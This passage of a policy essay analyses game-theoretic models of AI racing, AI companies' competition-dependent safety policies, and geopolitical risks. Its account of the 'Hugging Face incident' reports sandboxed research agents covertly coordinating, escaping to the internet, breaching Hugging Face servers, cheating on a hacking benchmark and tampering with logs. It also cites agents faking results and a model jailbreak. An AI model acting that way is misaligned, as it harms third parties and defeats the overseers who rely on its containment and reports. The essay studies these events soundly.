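$$\lambda \geq (1 - g)(\alpha - \beta)$$

Suppose that safety research moves at half of full speed, so $g = 0.5$, and that $\alpha - \beta = 0.1$. Profits then grow by 10 per cent a year under racing and by 5 per cent under pacing. Racing adds five percentage points of growth, so pacing is at least as profitable once the effective hazard reaches 5 per cent a year.

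Both companies may race even when both would gain from pacing. A company that slows down while its rival races gives up its own growth and is still harmed by the rival's. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium, a situation in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, until the hazard exceeds $(1 - g)\alpha$. If $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.2$, this threshold is 15 per cent. Racing is the only equilibrium when the hazard is below 5 per cent. Between 5 and 15 per cent, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Above 15 per cent, pacing is an equilibrium but permanent racing isn't.

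The middle range is a trust game played over time. In one of the paper's examples, a company slightly ahead considers slowing down against a rival that will race whatever happens. Slowing down would give it a payoff of 0.3396, about 1.5 per cent less than the 0.3448 it would get from racing. A company that cares only about profit won't accept even that small loss. It would slow down if it expected the rival to slow down too after catching up. Each company can also threaten to race forever if the other breaks this arrangement, and the threat is believable because racing would then be in its own interest.

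Washington would dislike two features of the pacing equilibrium. First, the leader loses its lead, because it slows down while the follower keeps racing until it draws level. The two then pace together, and that arrangement lasts. Second, the leader won't start pacing if safety research has fallen too far behind, because existing systems remain dangerous during a pause and waiting for the research to catch up would sacrifice too much growth. If that is right, agreeing on pacing is much easier early on than after years of racing.

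Hidden progress makes pacing harder. If a company's models become visible only when it deploys them, after a delay, it can race in secret during the delay and gain a lasting lead before its rival notices. In the example, with $r = 0.12$ and a constant hazard of 6 per cent beyond the boundary, pacing can survive a delay of up to about 17 months, but at 5.5 per cent the limit falls to about eight and a half months. Below 5 per cent no amount of openness helps, and from 15 per cent pacing can survive any delay, though joint racing also remains possible. The numbers are illustrative, but they show that openness matters most when the case for pacing is only just strong enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

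This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' warning about too much information, but the companies here can respond to what they learn. A team is tempted to cut corners when it learns that a rival is close behind, but it has a reason not to cheat if it knows the rival will quickly find out. A good inspection system would show whether a developer is keeping to an agreed pace without revealing exactly how close the race is, though this may be difficult in practice.

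Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies, but they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. A government that cares mainly about relative power would have a $\beta$ almost as large as its $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.29$, the first cutoff falls from 5 to 0.5 per cent, because two countries that both speed up gain almost no advantage over each other. The upper cutoff stays at 15 per cent. So in this model, intense rivalry makes a joint slowdown more attractive but doesn't make either country more willing to slow down first.

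### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first circulated in December 2025, comes to a much bleaker conclusion. Two players are close to deploying artificial general intelligence. Whoever deploys first pays a cost $I$ and gains a prize $V$ if the AI is safe, which has probability $\pi$. If it isn't, both players suffer a disaster of size $D$. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs to the leader and the follower are

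$$L = \pi V - (1 - \pi)D - I, \qquad F = -(1 - \pi)D$$

The disaster term is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels when the player compares the two. The player should therefore deploy as soon as $V$ exceeds $I/\pi$, however terrible the disaster would be. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

In one example, deployment costs 10, is safe with probability 0.85 and otherwise causes a disaster with a loss of 200. A player deploys once the prize is worth more than about 11.8, although deployment has a positive expected value only above 47.1. If the prize is worth 30, deploying first brings an expected loss of 14.5 and letting the rival deploy brings an expected loss of 30, so both players would try to deploy first. Tan calls the range between 11.8 and 47.1 the suicide region. Raising the disaster loss to 1,000 would move the upper end to about 188 but leave the lower end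 unchanged, so a worse disaster enlarges the region without deterring anyone.

A player who thinks it is more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If it believes the rival's AI would be safe with probability 0.80, letting the rival go first adds 10 units of expected harm, which equals the cost of deploying in this example. The player would deploy an AI worth nothing to keep the rival from deploying a less safe one. This may be sensible if the player really is more careful, but both sides can believe that about themselves, and at least one must be wrong. The careful builder's argument for taking part in AI development faces the same problem.

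Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive as long as its rival doesn't strike either. In the AI race, he argues, waiting offers no protection. He therefore doesn't expect smaller disasters to slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. He proposes making reckless developers deposit large sums, which they would forfeit if they deployed without a safety certificate, and guaranteeing the loser a share of the prize. In the example above, a share of about 43 per cent would eliminate the suicide region.

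### Why the models disagree

The cancellation in Tan's model depends on the choice he gives the players. Each compares deploying first with letting the rival deploy at the same moment and with the same chance of disaster, so neither considers the option that nobody deploys. If the prize is worth 30 and the rival would wait, deploying would lose 14.5 units and waiting would lose nothing. The leader expects a loss from deploying everywhere in the suicide region, by definition, so waiting is the best reply to a rival that waits. The players are in a trust game, and the model assumes that neither trusts the other to wait.

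He acknowledges part of this. He says his model describes a race already under way, in which the other side accelerates by default, and that a player could put safety first if it had reliable evidence that its rival would be unable to deploy for a long time. He adds that this caution might not last, since a player who learns that it is about to lose may deploy something unsafe in desperation.

Roussel and colleagues get a more hopeful result partly because of how they model a pause. In their formulas, a state that pauses can still win the contest. It wins half the time if both states pause, and 18 per cent of the time if an equal rival races. Their pause is closer to slow, careful development than to the moratorium in their title.

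The earlier example can be adapted to a strict halt by assuming that a state that pauses never builds superintelligence, and that a world where neither builds it is worth 0.5, halfway between winning and losing. If the rival races, the chance of catastrophe is now 15 per cent whatever the state does, and racing adds a 42.5 per cent chance of a safe win. The harm from catastrophe, $C$, cancels out, as in Tan's model, so racing is the best reply however large $C$ is. But if the rival has stopped, racing has an expected value of $0.85 - 0.15C$ and stopping has a value of 0.5, so stopping is better once $C$ is above about 2.3.

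Both papers can therefore be right about the same situation. The prospect of a worse catastrophe gives a country no more reason to halt alone against an equal rival that will race regardless, but much more reason to join a halt that the other side is keeping. The models support Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum on a related point. The two take no position on whether a country should race against an opponent that is certain to race, because they think no opponent is certain to race and that racing makes the other side more likely to do so.

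According to Tan, the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) finds that restraint can become stable once the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of moving first. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), finds that adding the accumulated risks of misuse, loss of control and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation. Neither result shows that a country should stop alone.

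None of the main models includes drafting. To the extent that Chinese progress depends on American progress, an American halt would also delay the Chinese system that might cause a disaster. The chance of catastrophe in a given period would then be lower if America paused, even if China carried on, so the cancellation would be incomplete. The less China depends on American progress, the closer the situation is to Tan's.

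### What the models can't tell us about governments

Nobody has measured the winner's advantage or the cost of catastrophe, and small changes in either can move a country from one game to another. Each government's choice also depends on what it believes about them. If American leaders thought a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as losing and Chinese leaders thought it only as bad as losing, then in Roussel and colleagues' model of two equal rivals, America would pause and China would race. Persuading Chinese officials of the danger might then do more good than any change in American policy. The roles would be reversed if American officials were the ones who underestimated the danger.

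When a game has more than one equilibrium, the mathematics doesn't determine which one the players will reach. That depends on history, habits and how the players interpret each other's behaviour. Experiments can help a little. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) puts people and AI models in an idealised race where a safe move gains one step and an unsafe move gains one and a half but carries a growing risk of losing everything. People's strategies varied more than those of the AI models, which tended to extremes. These results are a limited guide to how governments would act, because the players risked only their own winnings and a government might be risking everyone's lives.

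Governments may also ask AI models for advice. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests based on classic games, includes a prisoner's dilemma in which a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or build them faster. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to build them faster, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit them. The benchmark treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and adopting safe practices as a stag hunt, and two countries may be playing both games at once.

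The models also treat each country as one person with a single set of preferences. Roussel and colleagues admit this is unrealistic, and note that an American administration thinks about the next election as well as the next decade. A president might refuse a pause that was good for the country because it looked weak, or accept a bad one because it was popular. Other countries could also join the race, and Armstrong and colleagues' results suggest this would usually make it more dangerous.

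Governments also don't choose the safety level themselves. In the United States, several companies decide how long to test each model and when to release it, and each has competitors much closer to it than China is.

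## What competition has done to safety at AI companies

If the game models are right, competition should already have made the American AI companies less cautious. The clearest evidence is that Anthropic and OpenAI both have written safety policies under which they may take fewer precautions if their competitors are careless.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, listing levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's safety procedures couldn't keep up. The version that took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this version the policy's most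 significant update yet.

In its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it fears that if it paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and responsible developers could no longer do safety research. It also says that "this situation has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore gave up the promise because it expected competitors to force this choice on it, before any had done so.

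Some commitments to delay remain, but they depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
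| Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong case for its safety | To be at least as safe as they are, and to delay until it is |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt as cheaply | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor is close behind and careless | No promise to delay |

Anthropic's own list leaves out the situation in the last row, which is the most dangerous one in the game models. The first promise lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", and Anthropic doesn't say how long a significant lead is. The second promise is the sensible policy in a trust game, but one careless competitor can release Anthropic from it.

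The new policy still requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other developers impose anyway, its board and a separate oversight trust must both approve. After readers asked for clarification, Anthropic (2026) added in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. But it is also free not to pause, and the old policy was valuable because it limited that freedom.

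Competition was only one of the reasons for the change. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also says that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to meet the highest security standards alone. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who pushed for the change, says that earlier versions of the policy had always included a warning that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The writer accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong copy replies that Anthropic could have stated such a condition directly, and that the old text read as unconditional. The commenter's argument is stronger, because a warning that a promise might change is much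 weaker than a promise that applies only if others make it too.

OpenAI had added a similar clause to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. If another developer builds or releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also announce the adjustment, ensure that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". Fortune (2025) reports that the company had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk".

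The clause turns the replacement argument into company policy. If a dangerous capability is already available, one more supplier may add little danger. But the condition about overall risk has the same weakness as the reasoning of Glover's bandits, who each took one bean from every plate. Five companies could each be right that relaxing their own model's safeguards adds almost no risk, and together add a great deal. Requiring each company to keep stronger safeguards than the careless company doesn't prevent this, because the careless company may have hardly any.

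So far OpenAI's framework has also restrained the company. In August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it slowed development until it had suitable safeguards, as the framework required.

### The Hugging Face incident

In the spring of 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. It ran agents based on them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that mostly had no internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, in May agents began leaving notes for one another in a shared service that supplied them with software. By May 26 some had used the same service to reach the internet, and a team at OpenAI noticed around that time. On June 27 a security alert led staff to an evaluation whose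 agents were using the service as a message board. The staff advised that it wasn't necessary to stop the evaluation.

The agents' activity took the service down on July 4. OpenAI removed the access they had gained, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its hacking evaluations on July 7. By the next day, agents had set up a new message board and regained internet access. They were working on a difficult hacking test called ExploitGym and searched for the answers. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until July 20.

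OpenAI asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026) summarises the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board. Within four hours, they found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept the cheat, partly by tampering with logs.

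The effort was pointless because OpenAI's scorer didn't make the check that the agents were trying to get past, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Of the tasks the agents discussed on the board, 93 per cent came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI had switched off many of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. It has since found that its existing monitoring system, which was not running on these evaluations, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

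### Whether haste was to blame

This resembles the accident that the racing models predict, and some of the facts suggest haste. OpenAI let an evaluation continue after an alert, and it resumed testing two days after discovering that agents had taken over an internal service. It also hadn't extended its monitoring to a test in which it had deliberately removed other protections. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

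Each of these decisions has another plausible explanation. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its importance, although another team had seen agents using it in late May. That would be a failure of communication, which can happen in a company with no competitors. The agents were also taking a safety test, and OpenAI had no plan to sell the model that did most of the damage, so it wasn't hurrying to release it, though it may still have been hurrying its research.

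OpenAI's technical report doesn't mention competitive pressure, but it covers only technical lessons, and the company is reviewing its response to earlier warnings separately. The outside investigation wasn't designed to determine whether competition played a part either. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only July 7 to 13, so the decision of June 27 fell outside their main task. According to METR's summary, reposted by beSpacific (2026), three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. The LessWrong post *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* objects that OpenAI's report includes none of its employees' reasoning. To find out whether haste mattered, investigators would need to know who decided to continue, what deadlines they faced and what they thought they would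 lose by delaying.

The reports therefore neither support nor rule out the claim that competition caused the incident. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. If investigators examined the decisions behind such cases as well as the models' behaviour, they could see how often deadlines played a part.

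The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that the 2025 update to the framework followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Competition is an obvious explanation, but automated tests can also shorten a review without making it worse, so the length of a review is a poor measure of its quality unless we also know what the reviewers stopped doing.

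The incident weakens the case for building new models at full speed and delaying only their release. These agents did their damage from inside OpenAI, so a later release date would not have prevented it.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some training despite competition. On August 18 it announced that it had suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and Astra's possible hacking abilities. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), though smaller runs continued. OpenAI moved staff to safety and security work and later said the changes had come "at significant cost and delays to frontier research".

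Other companies held back too. Anthropic reported at the end of August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and stopped outside hacking evaluations. In September Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, although he suggested that the whole industry didn't need to slow down.

These pauses were short compared with the American lead over China, which is six and a half months, or about 28 weeks. A two-week pause is 7 per cent of that lead, and Anthropic's later decision to postpone pre-training its next model by at least six weeks is at least 21 per cent. The true loss is probably smaller, because other work went on. If drafting halves the loss, as estimated earlier, the two pauses would shorten the lead by about one week and three weeks respectively. The companies evidently don't believe that every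 week counts, whatever officials say. But none of them has yet given up several months, which would be a far better test of whether they put safety ahead of their competitive position.

The end of the August pause was less encouraging. OpenAI says some work resumed under stronger controls while other work remained paused. It restarted the largest run on August 28, ten days after announcing the pause, and began releasing Astra on September 3. By late September, after further incidents with its agents, OpenAI had announced a broader pause in training and testing its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its permitted tasks in internal tests.

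OpenAI may have restarted too soon in August and then had to stop again. Or its new monitoring may have caught problems that OpenAI would previously have missed, which would make the second pause a sign of improvement. The shelved release is the strongest evidence for the second explanation, because OpenAI gave up a product on the basis of its own tests, whereas the August pause followed an attack that another company had already made public.

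Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the August pause as a positive sign. She argues in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that pacing means giving developers "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than imposing a fixed delay. Axios adds that nothing guarantees developers will take that time, and that several people who had led safety work at OpenAI had recently left.

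A rule that staff agree on in advance can help, because it takes some decisions away from people under pressure to continue. Since the incident, OpenAI has expected staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If that rule had been in force on June 27, and the alert had counted as severe, the evaluation would probably have stopped.

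### Rivals at home and rivals in China

Anthropic's policy refers to "competitors" and "other AI developers" and never names China. OpenAI's clause refers to "another frontier AI model developer". These terms could include Chinese companies, but both companies' nearest competitors are American. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident doesn't cite China as a reason for anything the company did. When OpenAI declared a "code red" and moved resources to ChatGPT, Built In described the contest as one to dominate how consumers use AI. Karpf calls the industry's competition a race for market share and investors' money.

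Amodei cites both kinds of rivalry, blaming "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" for the risk that companies neglect safety, and arguing that they shouldn't stop altogether because authoritarian states must not build AI first. In these documents, China is mainly a reason to keep building, while commercial competition explains why it is hard to be careful. This is a small sample from two companies, and policy documents may avoid geopolitics for legal or diplomatic reasons, whereas executives who talk to politicians have an incentive to mention China more often.

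The two rivalries limit different kinds of pause. If one American company stops for six weeks, it could lose six weeks to every American competitor, some of which may have been only weeks behind it. If all the American companies stop together, their order hardly changes, and China gains six weeks at most. A company that says it would lose too much by pausing alone may well be right, but China is seldom the main reason. If it says the whole industry would lose too much by pausing for six weeks, it needs an argument about China, and a lead of half a year makes that argument weak. The same argument would be much stronger against a joint pause of a year.

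Defenders of racing can answer that competition at home keeps the United States ahead. Companies that fear one another spend more on chips and take more risks in research, so an agreement that relaxed this pressure might set the country back by more than the weeks it lasted. This worry is reasonable for permanent limits on competition but less convincing for a short pause, because during the pause the companies would still be preparing to compete afterward.

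China also affects safety through its influence on American policy. American companies can't easily agree to slow down. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. Yet one of the reasons Anthropic gave for weakening its policy was that governments had begun to put competitiveness ahead of safety. When officials cite China as a reason to reject common rules, each company has to compete with others that may take fewer precautions. China indirectly makes it harder for companies to slow down, but the obstacle is an American policy that American officials could change.

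### How careful Chinese developers are

When safety promises depend on what competitors do, it matters how careful Chinese developers are. The evidence that they test less is suggestive but incomplete. Anthropic found that few leading Chinese companies publish safety results, but the others may have run tests without publishing them. Chinese regulators do require tests, but these are mostly political and may do little to detect dangerous abilities.

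The American government's tests are more direct evidence. In them, a DeepSeek model complied with far more malicious requests than American models did. The difference is too large to attribute easily to bias, but the tests measure only how well a finished model resists misuse. A developer can test a model thoroughly and still release it with weak safeguards.

None of this evidence shows how well Chinese companies contain their models during training, which is where OpenAI failed. OpenAI had a detailed safety policy and published a good deal about its tests, but its agents attacked another company for days before OpenAI noticed. A Chinese developer that publishes nothing may have worse controls, or similar incidents that are not known outside the company.

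Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors applies only if the company has strong evidence that all the relevant ones are careful. Once Chinese companies are close to building highly capable models, their failure to disclose safety testing could release Anthropic from that commitment, even if they were testing thoroughly in private.

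## Concentration of power, between states and within the leading one

Careful testing can stop an AI system from doing something its developers didn't want, but it doesn't protect against owners who use a system that works as intended to gain too much power. They might be a government that uses AI to dominate other countries, or a small group that uses it to dominate its own. Supporters of American leadership mostly worry about a dominant China. But an American lead may look just as threatening to Beijing, and a small group could seize power in any country that leads, including the United States.

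### How a defensive lead looks from the other side

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make another state less safe. The second state responds with steps of its own, which alarm the first, and both may end up less secure although neither meant to attack. The dilemma is worst when the same tools can be used for defence and attack. An AI model that finds flaws in Firefox for its developers to fix can also find flaws for spies to exploit. Chinese officials who learn that Americans are training such a model can't tell from the model itself whether it is meant for defence or attack, and American officials have the same difficulty with Chinese models.

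American statements haven't made this easier. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to achieve "robust military superiority" through AI, which might lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. He was describing a world in which democracies would be safe, but a Communist government could easily read his words as a threat to its existence. Katzke and Futerman quote both phrases and conclude that such proposals give China and Russia good reason to fear for their security.

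AI also makes it harder for each side to judge how strong the other is. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles, and that tests of them are imprecise. Two governments might each believe they were ahead. One might have secretly hacked the other's computer systems, leaving the victim to enter a confrontation without knowing how weak it was. A state that thought it was falling behind might hand some decisions about nuclear weapons to machines. The Soviet "dead hand" launch system is a precedent for this.

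One way to reduce the alarm is to share AI safety research, which Rendall and colleagues recommend because no state gains when its rival loses control of an AI. For the same reason, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union during the Cold War about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The parallel isn't exact, because a lock doesn't make a warhead more powerful, whereas a method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army. Even so, sharing research on detecting dangerous behaviour would probably give a rival little military advantage.

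### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman give the strongest version of this worry. Their paper's title refers to proposals for an American superintelligence project modelled on the Manhattan Project. They accept the assumptions behind such a project and ask what a rival would do if they were true.

1. The first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, even over states with nuclear weapons.
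2. States put their own survival first, and they understand what superintelligence could do.
3. A rival will therefore see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its survival.
4. Once the project succeeds, the rival will be unable to resist, so it has to act beforehand.
5. An American race to superintelligence therefore gives the rival a reason to attack before it is finished.

The argument for a race depends on the first two premises. If superintelligence brought no decisive advantage, coming second would be tolerable, and if China didn't understand its importance, the United States would have nobody to race against. Katzke and Futerman add that the advantage would have to arrive suddenly, because if it grew gradually, rivals could keep up with their own projects or interfere while they still had time.

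A rival might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories, or even tactical nuclear weapons, in the hope of keeping the conflict short of all-out nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to very advanced AI in which the players who fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. This is only weak evidence, because players risk much less than real governments do.

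A racing state could avoid the danger in three ways, each with a problem. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race. It might hide its progress, but it would be hard to conceal the enormous data centres, electricity use and many researchers that a project of this size needs. Or a rival might hold back because it expected to win, but that would require a contest so close that neither side could take time for safety without falling behind.

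If a rival can steal the project's research or model weights, it can keep pace, and the United States gains little by racing. If it can't, it has more reason to use force. Moving the work into one heavily guarded place would make theft harder but would also give an attacker a single target.

The fourth and fifth steps are the most doubtful, because attacking a nuclear power also threatens the attacker's survival. Suppose a rival considers nuclear war and American domination equally bad, and thinks the American project has a 50 per cent chance of leading to domination. An attack would cut that to 20 per cent, but with a 25 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war. The total chance of disaster if it attacks is 25 per cent plus a fifth of the remaining 75, or 40 per cent, so attacking looks safer than waiting. But if the project had only a 30 per cent chance of leading to domination, and an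 attack cut that to 12, attacking would leave a 34 per cent chance of disaster and waiting would be safer.

These figures are invented, but they illustrate how the temptation to attack grows as the project nears success. For now, Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and that a government might take the same risk if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is already in dispute.

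Katzke and Futerman's trap argument is a weak objection to current American AI policy, but a much stronger one to Aschenbrenner's plan to gain an overwhelming military advantage within a few years. They acknowledge that the United States can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. A defender of that more modest aim can accept most of their argument.

### Deterrence by sabotage

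In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, think that the threat of attack might prevent a race instead of turning it into a war. A state wouldn't try to dominate others through AI, they reason, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War expectation that any nuclear attack would bring a devastating reply.

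They deny recommending attacks. They think states can already threaten one another's AI projects, for instance through cyberattacks, and that the task is to make the resulting standoff stable. The idea is attractive because it doesn't require trust and gives a state that is behind some protection without having to catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who consider deterrence promising, observe that it would slow both sides down, whereas a race speeds both up.

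The main difficulty with sabotage is knowing when to act. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate for an attack that nobody could overlook. Sabotage has to come before the dangerous system exists, in response to a training run that may look like any other. A government that acts too early attacks an ordinary commercial project, but if it waits for clear proof, it may be too late. The imprecise tests that Rendall and colleagues describe make both mistakes more likely.

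Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that sabotage could do more than delay AI, even if it held back the most advanced projects for a while, and they warn that it could escalate into military conflict. The risk of escalation grows if AI projects become hard to hack, because states would then have to threaten missile strikes. But American companies have to become hard to hack to keep spies away from their models, so protecting the American lead makes a rival that relies on sabotage more dependent on military force.

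If MAIM worked, the most ambitious argument for leading would be much weaker. The United States could still sell better products and defend its networks with better tools, but it couldn't use its lead to reach a decisive advantage, because getting close would set off the sabotage. China couldn't either, which would remove the reason to fear that a Chinese lead of a few months would be fatal.

### Defeat, war and loss of control

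Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of a race: a rival might overtake the United States, the race might start a war, and humans might lose control of the AI. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races, but the third is new. They think it could be far worse than the others because it could kill everyone, including the winners, though they don't claim it is the most likely of the three.

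American officials mostly talk about the first danger, and that can make the others worse. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that officials who apply the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" to AI might accept a ten per cent or greater risk of losing control of it to avoid falling behind.

Katzke and Futerman instead treat the dangers as successive barriers that a country must pass to win. It must avoid a war, then keep control of its superintelligence, then keep its own political system intact. If it had a 90 per cent chance of passing each barrier, it would have only a 73 per cent chance of passing all three. Defenders of racing tend to overlook the last barrier because they assume that American democracy would survive an American victory.

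### What American leadership means for allies

Many of those defenders also speak of a victory for democracies in general. In June 2026, the other democracies had a chance to see how far that was true.

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and kept tighter control over a related model, Mythos 5. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the American government directed the company to bar all foreign nationals from both models, whether inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everybody.

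Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. The government's letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic is an interested party, and the government hasn't published its evidence. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 and that Fable 5 returned the next day.

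The loss of access alarmed allied politicians. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, quotes several of them, including Al Carns, a British member of parliament, who said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe said that other people can unplug any infrastructure they control. French politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella joined the calls for Europe to control its own AI, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said, "It is never a good idea to have one option," in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

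The law professor Théodore Christakis thinks Europeans misread the episode. He argues that the order, whether a legitimate or a disproportionate response to a security problem, was not a deliberate "kill switch" against allies. The ban was short and Americans lost access too, which supports his view. But allies can worry without suspecting malice, because a hospital that relies on a model would lose it even if Washington switched it off by mistake.

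Cameron Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about American surveillance. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (2026), he recalls that President Barack Obama reassured Americans that one of the programmes didn't apply to US citizens, which alarmed everyone else. European courts have since struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States. Kerry believes that the Anthropic order did similar damage because it treated allies as adversaries, and that it undermined the administration's plan to export American AI.

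It is unclear whether allies can do much about their dependence. According to Nolan, the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and the European Union gets more than 80 per cent of its technology from outside. The EU plans to triple its data centre capacity in five to seven years. Kerry counts 46 countries with publicly funded AI projects of their own. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese open models would be an attractive back-up for some purposes, but that no other country was close enough to the United States in data centres or chips to make the administration hesitate. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton business school, expects unilateral control to give Washington more leverage in the short term but push allies away in the long term.

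An ally might still much prefer an American lead to a Chinese one. Washington restored access within three weeks, and Americans criticised the order openly while it was in force. But such an ally has more to gain from guaranteed access than from a few more months of American lead. Without that guarantee, it has a reason to build its own models, which would add to the number of countries competing. Nolan reports that Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, responded to the order by criticising Britain for putting safety regulation ahead of building competitive AI.

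### Ruling without soldiers, officials or workers

In March 1920, rebel troops marched into Berlin and declared a new German government. Officials refused to carry out its orders, a general strike shut down the city, and the coup collapsed within a week. The plotters had enough soldiers to occupy the ministries, but they couldn't run the country without civil servants, railwaymen and electricity workers.

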